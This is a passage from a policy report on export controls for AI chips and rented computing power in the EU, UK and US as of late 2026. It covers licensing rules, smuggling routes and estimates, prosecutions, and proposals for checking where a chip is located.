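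The strongest argument that renting out a supercomputer requires a licence is that it could count as technical assistance. The EU definition covers technical support for such things as repair, development and testing, "or any other technical service". But the examples it then gives are instruction, advice, training, passing on skills and consulting, all of which involve human expertise. Even if a rental does count, Article 8 requires a licence only if the assistance relates to a listed item and the authority has told the provider that the item may serve one of the uses in Article 4, such as nuclear weapons. A provider that knows of such a use must report it. German officials might therefore be able to stop a rental to a nuclear weapons laboratory, but not one to a chatbot company.

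The rental to the Hangzhou customer is therefore none of the three. The EU definitions lead to the same answer that BIS gave in 2009.

The result in the UK is the same, for slightly different reasons. Great Britain's assimilated Regulation defines electronic exports in nearly the same words. The Export Control Act 2002 defines technical assistance more broadly, to include services that someone could use in connection with developing, producing or using goods or technology. Rented computing power might well fit this definition. But the Act only gives ministers the power to make controls, and the controls they have made on technical assistance with dual-use items mainly concern weapons of mass destruction. Ministers might be able to use this power to restrict rentals without a new Act. However, the power covers only assistance provided abroad, so they would have to explain how a service that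 runs on a machine in London is provided outside the UK.

The EU has used sanctions to restrict rented computing power. Its nineteenth sanctions package against Russia, in October 2025, banned supplying certain AI and high-performance computing services to the country. This shows that EU governments can control remote access when they agree to, but they did so outside the dual-use Regulation and for one country that was already under heavy sanctions.

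The Frankfurt operator therefore needs permission from the US government but not from the German authorities. If it had bought AI chips not subject to US law, it would not need permission from anyone.

### Selling chips to China in December 2026

The United States has loosened its controls on direct sales while moving to tighten those on rentals. In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 to approved Chinese customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January 2026 by replacing the presumption of refusal for such chips with case-by-case review. More powerful chips, such as the B200, still face a presumption of refusal.

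The export licences carry unusual conditions. According to the Federal Register (2026), a maker may ship no more than half as much of a product to China and Macau as it has shipped to US customers, and the Chinese buyer must screen for unauthorised remote users. Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants* reports that the US government also takes 25% of the revenue.

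By 11 May 2026, BIS had approved 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips for companies with Chinese ties, out of more than 3.4 million requested, according to the Associated Press' *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). If they were all H200s, they would have about 1,160 times the computing power that a foreign data centre may rent to Chinese companies without a licence. The two policies can be reconciled, since BIS also considers rentals above the threshold case by case. But given the number of chips it has approved, the US government cannot be trying to keep all H200-class computing power from Chinese companies. It seems to want to decide which companies get it, and on what terms.

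Approvals are a poor measure of deliveries. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that none of the approved chips had shipped by May. Nvidia then earned $2.4 billion from H200 sales to China in the three months to October, but in November it said it had stopped all such shipments, including licensed ones. As of early December, the law allowed these sales, but Nvidia was not making them.

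Congress may soon narrow what the law allows. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that on 3 December the last senator whose approval was needed agreed to attach three bills to the annual defence act. Congress had not yet passed the act, though it has passed one every year for half a century. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of chips of the B200's generation to China for at least 18 months and restrict Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips abroad. An earlier draft, described by Lau and colleagues, would have made the ban permanent. The Chip Security Act would require a way to track the location or inventory of exported AI chips.

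A separate bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the Commerce Department authority to regulate the renting of chips abroad, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. The House has passed it but the Senate has not, and it will lapse unless it is enacted before the outgoing Congress ends in January. The remote-access provisions in the AI Overwatch Act could instead settle some of the doubts about BIS's authority, depending on their final wording.

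The remaining bill in the defence package, the Match Act, concerns chipmaking machines and would affect Europe most directly. It would give American officials a period to persuade allies to adopt matching restrictions on sales to China, and would then direct the administration to impose controls beyond US borders. ASML, which expects about 20% of its revenue this year to come from China, would need American permission to service restricted machines there, even if the Dutch government had no objection.

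## Enforcing compute restrictions across borders

By the best available estimates, Chinese buyers obtained hundreds of thousands of smuggled AI chips in 2024 and 2025 despite American controls. Most of the known routes ran through Southeast Asia. European authorities have jurisdiction over a server only at the start of such a route. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has jurisdiction over the server all the way to China, but has few resources and depends on help from other governments.

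### From Hamburg to Kuala Lumpur to Shenzhen

Suppose that in December 2026 a distributor in Hamburg sells a server with eight H200s to a data-centre company in Kuala Lumpur, which resells it a month later to a buyer in Shenzhen.

The first chance to stop the server is before it leaves the warehouse. The distributor needs a licence from BAFA, the German licensing authority, and normally has to supply an end-use statement. It also needs a licence from BIS, because Malaysia is one of the five countries BIS added in November. If either authority refuses, the sale should not go ahead. If the first buyer were in Japan, neither authority would normally review the sale in advance, because the general licence EU001 would cover the export and the American destination rule would not require a licence.

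Under Article 21 of the EU's Dual-Use Regulation, the exporter must show customs officers proof of the licence. The Dutch authorities can still hold a server leaving through Rotterdam under a licence from BAFA, the German licensing authority, if they suspect that BAFA lacked relevant information or that circumstances have changed. They must then consult BAFA, which has 10 working days to reply, or 30 in exceptional cases. If BAFA stands by the licence or doesn't answer in time, the Dutch must release the server immediately. American officials can warn the Dutch about a shipment but cannot seize it in Rotterdam.

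Once a server arrives in Malaysia, German and Dutch officials have no power over it, but Malaysian customs officers do. In October 2026 they seized AI servers worth about $12.1 million at Kuala Lumpur's airport and linked them to a smuggling syndicate, according to Evertiq's *Malaysia seizes AI servers in suspected chip smuggling network* (2026).

American officials also carry out checks abroad. Technology Magazine's *Arrests Made as Millions of Nvidia Chips Smuggled into China* describes an invoice for more than $28.4 million that named a customer in Singapore. US export control officers found no such company at the listed address. But such checks can fail. In a larger case, prosecutors allege that smugglers set up dummy servers for an American officer to inspect after the real ones had gone to China.

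Under US law, the resale to Shenzhen is a reexport that needs a BIS licence, so the Malaysian company breaks American law if it sells without one, but it breaks no EU export rule. German prosecutors could pursue the distributor if it knew about the Chinese buyer from the start or misled BAFA, but not merely because its customer resold the server. BAFA could still refuse later licences for the same customer, since Article 15 requires it to consider the risk of diversion.

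After that, recovering the server is close to impossible. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) notes that selling export-controlled chips is legal within China. NVIDIA says it does not service or support diverted systems, which makes them less attractive but clearly hasn't deterred buyers.

The server could also travel from Malaysia to China through Frankfurt airport. Article 7 lets the German authorities prohibit the transit of a listed item, but only if the item is or may be intended for one of the weapons or military uses in Article 4. They could not use this power to stop a server bound for an ordinary Chinese internet company, even if they knew the sale lacked an American licence.

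If the distributor were in Leeds, the Export Control Joint Unit would decide on the licence, Border Force could detain the server, and HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC) would investigate a breach. Their powers over the later resale would be about as limited as those of the German authorities.

### Penalties, staff and shared information

American law allows the longest prison sentences. Newsio's *U.S. uncovers scheme to reroute Nvidia GPUs worth $160 million to China* (2025) gives maximums of 20 years for conspiring to break export control law and 10 years for conspiring to smuggle. The British maximum is 10 years, but National Law Review reports that HMRC resolves most cases through a "compound settlement", a payment a company makes to avoid prosecution.

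HMRC's *Agreed compound settlements for strategic export and sanction offences* (2026) limits settlements to companies that reported the breach themselves and committed it inadvertently or because of weak internal controls. HMRC does not normally offer a settlement to a deliberate smuggler. In 2026 Airbus Operations paid more than £6.4 million, the highest settlement so far for strategic export offences, mainly for failing to keep accurate records of technology transfers under open general licences. Such records also matter for AI chips, because officials do not review sales under an open general licence beforehand.

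HMRC is also conducting more criminal investigations, with 51 in 2024–25, up from 5 in 2021–22 (HMRC, 2026). In February 2026 a court in Leeds sentenced a company director to two years and one month for exporting controlled scopes to Hong Kong without a licence, four years after Border Force first seized some of them. The sentence may deter other smugglers, but a diverted AI server would have done most of its useful work by then.

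In the EU, each member state sets its own penalties. Article 25 requires only that they be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive", so the same unlicensed shipment can lead to different punishments in Hamburg and Rotterdam.

Article 25 also provides for an Enforcement Coordination Mechanism, through which national authorities and the Commission confidentially exchange information about audits, detection, prosecutions and unauthorised exports. According to a Commission text on EU Monitor, the Commission has set up the mechanism and developed an electronic system for sharing information. The Regulation gives the mechanism no investigators and no power to seize goods, so acting on the information is still up to national authorities.

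Member states may also share data on suspicious buyers and smuggling routes, but the Regulation sets a minimum frequency only for licensing data, which they must exchange at least once a year. If a state bans an exporter from using the EU's general licences, it must tell the others, unless its own authority concludes that the exporter won't try to export through another member state.

These arrangements are for member states, so they don't cover the UK. Article 29 encourages dialogues with other countries, which can include exchanging information. British and German officials can also cooperate case by case.

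Mulassano reports in the Italian newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore that EU authorities blocked 487 dual-use transactions worth €200 million in 2024 because of security risks. They issued 18,549 specific licences that year, about 38 for every blocked transaction. General licences accounted for another 112,794 authorisations and notifications, or 85% of the total, which shows how much European export control depends on companies following published conditions. These figures cover all dual-use goods and come from the year before the EU added AI chips to its list, so they do not show how strictly officials treat such chips.

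BIS is also under-resourced, according to a paper on chip smuggling by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank (CNAS, 2025). Its enforcement budget had fallen in real terms, even though the agency had taken on far more work since 2022. That budget matters to European governments because no European authority can license the resale from Kuala Lumpur.

### How many chips reach China

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, estimates that smugglers had brought computing power equal to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate counts each B200 as more than two H100s. The central figure would be roughly a third of all AI computing power in China.

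Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways and then combined the results, giving more weight to the first:

- It added up chips that prosecutors or journalists say left legitimate supply chains, about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It reduced this figure for false or overstated claims and for chips that never reached China, then scaled it up for cases nobody detected. The result was about 530,000.
- It multiplied the number of sellers on the Chinese grey market by the chips each might sell in a year, then added chips that buyers imported without using such sellers. The result was about 700,000.

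The first method's estimate depends most on the share of smuggling that is detected, which nobody has measured for chips. Epoch AI's central assumption is 25%, with a range from 10% to 80%, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. If known cases had brought 130,000 H100-equivalents to China, a detection rate of 25% would imply a true total of 520,000, while 10% would imply 1.3 million and 80% about 160,000.

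Almost 90% of the allegations in the first method come from two cases. One is the alleged diversion of servers made by the American company Super Micro Computer, and the other involves Megaspeed, a Singapore company. Press reports say Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 NVIDIA chips, of which NVIDIA found about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000 or so may have gone to China, but the gap doesn't prove that, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of them did.

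The next table compares three estimates, using Epoch AI's conversion of the other two into H100-equivalents.

| Estimate | Period | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 103,000 | 13,000 to 599,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 159,000 | 64,000 to 419,000 |
| ChinaTalk | 2024 and 2025 | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | 2024 and 2025 | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

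Two of the three estimates rely partly on the one from CNAS. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, started from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI took its range for the number of sellers that year from CNAS. If CNAS misjudged the size of the grey market, the error probably affects all three estimates.

Trade statistics provide a separate check for smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Smuggling would explain the difference, but two countries' figures for the same trade often differ for innocent reasons, such as goods that only pass through a port. The statistics also do not show which servers held restricted chips.

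C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 shipments that carried restricted NVIDIA chips through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million in total. C4ADS also found 56 restricted chips in purchases by Chinese universities and research institutes. These totals are far smaller than Epoch AI's because C4ADS counted only chips named in the available documents, which would leave out any that smugglers described falsely.

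The combined evidence makes large-scale smuggling very likely, but does not show whether the total is closer to 300,000 or 1.5 million. Legal sales from the US could be on a similar scale. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that the January 2026 US rule could permit exports of up to one million H200-class chips.

### Prosecutions and investigations

In the largest prosecution, American prosecutors charged Super Micro co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw and two others in March 2026 with conspiring to smuggle servers to China. According to AP's *3 men are charged with conspiring to smuggle US artificial intelligence* (2026), the indictment alleges that a Southeast Asian company ordered $2.5 billion worth of servers at the direction of two of the defendants, and that at least $510 million worth went to China. The larger figure is the value of the orders, though it is often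 quoted as the amount smuggled.

Fortune (2026) reports that Liaw pleaded not guilty. Another defendant, the contractor Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. Prosecutors had accused Sun of helping to stage the dummy servers. The third defendant was still a fugitive in March. Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro.

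American authorities have also brought smaller cases. In December 2025 they announced that they had broken up a network that had trafficked or tried to traffic more than $160 million of NVIDIA chips, and that a Houston company and its owner had pleaded guilty. Dent (2026), in *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*, reports an arrest involving $300 million of AI chips and says US officials have criticised NVIDIA's checks on its customers.

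Asian governments have begun to act too. In Taiwan, prosecutors had detained seven people by late July 2026, including a man whom news agencies identified as a senior NVIDIA manager. The case concerns about 50 servers worth $21 million. Taiwan has no law that specifically makes it a crime to export AI chips to China, according to IBTimes UK's *Nvidia's Most Advanced AI Servers Reached China Despite US Export Controls*, so the prosecutors are relying on offences such as forgery and breach of trust. Jacobs reports in *Taiwan just busted an alleged Nvidia GPU smuggling ring* that at least one shipment went through Japan. If so, hardware can be diverted even when it isn't shipped through Southeast Asia.

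Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports charges against a Chinese national over 917 smuggled servers. Tom's Hardware had earlier reported that Singapore's government confirmed an investigation into possible export control violations in the Megaspeed affair.

Europe has no known equivalent. The closest EU case is the February 2025 arrest of a Dutch company director (WorldECR, *Dutch tech company director arrested over alleged Russia sanctions evasion*, 2025). Investigators suspect the director of selling at least $24 million of motherboards and graphics cards to Russian buyers through Hong Kong, the United Arab Emirates and Cyprus. The case concerns sanctions, not the control-list entry for AI chips. If some of the goods did go through Cyprus, the shipments there stayed inside the EU, where most dual-use goods move without a licence.

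As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public prosecution in the EU or the UK over AI chips sent to China, but this does not prove that no such chips have left Europe. The EU entry applied for less than seven weeks of the period that Epoch AI studied. The British entry took effect in April 2024, but investigations take years. Smugglers may instead have preferred Southeast Asia, because NVIDIA's partners shipped far more servers there. It is also possible that nobody was looking for illegal exports.

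### Singapore under British and American law

In June 2026 the UK added Singapore, as a low-risk destination, to its open general licence for dual-use items. In November the US Bureau of Industry and Security put Singapore on its list of places with an unacceptable risk of diversion. An English company that sells an H200 server there now has to comply with both decisions.

Under British law, a company can use the open general licence, which covers AI servers, if it meets the conditions on registration, records, customs declarations and final destination. National Law Review warns that an incorrect customs declaration could be a criminal offence.

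Under American law, the answer depends mainly on who owns the buyer:

| Buyer in Singapore | British requirement | American requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Independent Singapore cloud company | Open general licence | BIS licence, decided case by case |
| Singapore subsidiary of an American cloud company | Open general licence | No destination licence, but monthly reports to BIS |
| Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese internet company | Open general licence, if the server will stay in Singapore | BIS licence, with a presumption of refusal unless the sale qualifies for case-by-case review |

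The English company must also ask what the buyer will do with the server. If the buyer runs a data centre, the November rule requires the seller to look into the centre's customers too. According to A&O Shearman, the seller must also tell the buyer that BIS permission will be necessary if the server is later put to a restricted use. A server already in transit when BIS published the rule on 19 November does not need the new licence if it arrives within 30 days.

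Neither country's licence satisfies the other's requirement. If the English company ships without BIS permission, it commits no British offence, so HMRC would have no reason to investigate. BIS could punish the company by cutting it off from American technology, which is a serious threat to any server dealer.

The British review of past licensing decisions covered dual-use goods in general and can have included only a few AI chips, while BIS was asking specifically where advanced chips go after delivery.

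In the UK's defence, the American destination rule did not require a licence for Singapore in June 2026 either. The conflict began only when BIS changed its policy five months later. Singapore also has its own export control law, and its authorities are investigating Megaspeed. Some of the evidence against Singapore concerns companies registered there whose servers were in Malaysia, or invoices that named a customer who wasn't there. But this evidence also weakens the case for an open licence, because the British exporter relies on the buyer's address and stated plans.

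BIS has the better evidence on AI chips. The UK could respond without removing Singapore from the open licence, which already excludes ten entries for exports to Singapore and South Korea. Ministers could also exclude 3A501.a.16 and 4A507 for Singapore alone. Companies would then have to apply for individual licences to send AI servers there, but could still ship most other dual-use goods under the open licence. British exporters probably sell few such servers, so the extra work should be modest.

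### The argument for control lists

Supporters of control lists can argue that governments share the same limits, companies know which exports are controlled, customs officers already know how to enforce a list, and allies can adopt one without accepting another country's jurisdiction.

EU, British and American limits are similar enough to cover the chips that matter most. EMSNow notes that the three sets of controls on emerging technologies are converging but not identical. They still differ on the A100. Its TPP is below the main limit of 6,000, but the EU has covered it since 20 November 2026 through an additional band for data-centre chips, which Great Britain does not appear to have adopted yet. Smugglers mostly want faster chips. Epoch AI estimates that about 83% of the chips smuggled in 2024 were H100s or H200s, and that newer chips such as the B200 made up about half of the total in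 2025. All of these chips are far above every main limit.

Lists also give companies more certainty than the American data-centre rule. A dealer can classify an H200 from its data sheet in a few minutes. A&O Shearman point out that BIS tells data centres to obtain a licence within 90 days if they already provide a "significant volume" of computing power to Chinese companies, but does not define the term. Companies can design around precise limits, and NVIDIA has repeatedly designed chips that fall just below them. Still, a vague limit would mainly disadvantage cautious companies.

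Using existing customs procedures to enforce export controls saves money, but those procedures concern the first export. An officer in Rotterdam can easily check whether a declared H200 server has a licence, but not whether the buyer in Kuala Lumpur will keep it. Customs can also do little about chips declared as something else unless officers open the box or receive a tip.

The strongest argument for control lists is that allies can agree on them. If Taiwan, Japan, Malaysia and Singapore all required a licence to send the same chips to China, their customs officers could stop a server containing those chips under local law. Prosecutors would need to prove that a listed item was exported without a licence, which is often simpler than proving fraud. No country would have to let American officials decide what its companies may resell.

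International agreement on export controls takes a long time and is only as effective as its weakest member. Wassenaar states have not agreed on an AI chip limit, and the EU adopted its own chip controls more than three years after the first American ones. Friendly countries also tend to exempt each other from individual licensing, so enforcement depends on the last friendly country the hardware passes through before China. A shared control list makes enforcement possible in each country, but each still has to pay for inspectors.

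### The argument for an AI compute regime

Those who want Europe to follow the American model can make four arguments, some stronger than others: performance limits quickly become outdated, per-chip limits ignore the number of chips, controls on goods don't cover remote use, and a state's control list applies only within its borders.

Any rule with a numerical limit becomes outdated as chips improve, so this is a weak argument against using a list. The EU's main limit of 6,000 may need to rise, because it already covers a gaming card that someone might post to Morocco, and engineers may find new ways to get useful AI work from chips below it. But BIS's limit for data centres also allows less than a third as many B300s as H100s, and it will allow even fewer chips of the next generation. The Commission updates its list every year, so a list may even be easier to keep current than a separate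 regime.

Companies can export some chips without any check on quantity. Officials see how many chips a company wants to export when they decide on an individual licence, and a global licence can include a limit on quantity. Neither safeguard applies to unlisted chips or to sales under general licences without such a limit. British ministers could easily close part of this gap by capping the number of AI servers that a company may send to each buyer under the open general licence and requiring a report on every sale. Counting unlisted chips such as the H20 would require a new kind of rule, and officials would have to collect data on a far larger market.

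A Chinese company can rent H100s in Frankfurt without an EU export licence, and Epoch AI's smuggling figures do not include rented computing power. Rental still leaves governments with more control than a sale does, because the operator can end the contract and the chips stay in Frankfurt. But that control helps only if the operator knows who its customers are and the government has legal grounds to intervene. German officials currently mostly lack those grounds, except where the customer is under sanctions or the case falls under the rules on weapons.

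A European rental rule would also cost European buyers and operators money. Data centres would have to investigate who owns their customers, which is easier for a large American cloud company than for a small European one. Customers who object to these checks could rent in another country. If Chinese demand moved to data centres in the Gulf or Virginia, European operators would lose revenue without any reduction in the computing power available to China. These costs are a reason to set a high threshold and coordinate with other governments, but they do not show that the gap is harmless.

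The EU and British dual-use lists do not apply beyond the border, but some European law does. In September 2026 HMRC announced that Illumina Cambridge had paid £7.4 million over its part in a supply of sanctioned goods between two foreign companies in its group. The goods were for export to Russia and other destinations, and none had been exported from the UK. British law can therefore cover a British company's conduct abroad when Parliament and ministers choose to extend it that far. Controlling the goods themselves abroad, whoever owns them, would be a much larger step.

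The EU might have a basis for claiming jurisdiction over foreign-made chips. The United States does so because the factories use American technology, and nearly all advanced chip factories also depend on machines from ASML, a Dutch company. A similar EU claim would impose on Malaysia and Singapore the same kind of jurisdiction that China criticises in American law, and the EU would need inspectors in countries where it now has no export control role.

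NVIDIA's chips fall under American law almost everywhere, so BIS already controls their resale, and many European officials may reasonably see no need for their own resale controls for now. Relying on BIS, however, leaves Europe dependent on decisions in Washington. BIS abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule four months after announcing it, and has since eased its policy on H200 sales to China. If BIS approves the resale of a server from Kuala Lumpur to Shenzhen, Germany has no legal say, even though BAFA licensed the original export. American jurisdiction would also be less useful for controlling powerful chips made without American technology.

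### Checking where a chip is

Some American legislators want a way to trace AI chips after export, which is the aim of the Chip Security Act now before Congress.

One way to check a chip's location is to measure how quickly it responds to a message. For example, a trusted server in Singapore sends a random number to an H200 chip in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 kilometres away. The chip signs the number with a secret key built into its hardware and returns it. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the round trip takes no more than 8 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,200 kilometres of Singapore. It cannot be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, because a round trip would take at least 17 milliseconds.

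A slow reply proves much less than a fast one, because networks are often congested. The method can confirm that a chip is roughly where it should be, but it cannot pinpoint one that has moved. It also needs a key that nobody can copy, or another machine in Malaysia could answer in the chip's place. With a secure key, a smuggler could no longer satisfy an inspector with an empty server case, which would have no chip to sign the message.

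Many honest owners would object to location checks. Some companies and public bodies keep their AI servers off the internet for security reasons, so those servers could not respond to a check, and neither could a chip in storage. European buyers may also not want an American manufacturer or government to know where their machines are. As a compromise, the owner could run the check and give the result only to the licensing authority, but officials would then need some assurance that the owner had not altered it. Chips already in use might not support the method.

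European authorities could use location checks without creating a full compute regime. If NVIDIA built the function into its chips to comply with American law, BAFA could probably make regular checks a condition of an individual licence for exports to Malaysia. If a server stopped responding, BAFA could ask the buyer for an explanation, warn BIS and the Malaysian authorities, and refuse to license further sales to that buyer. If the server had been moved to Shenzhen, however, BAFA could not order anyone there to return it.
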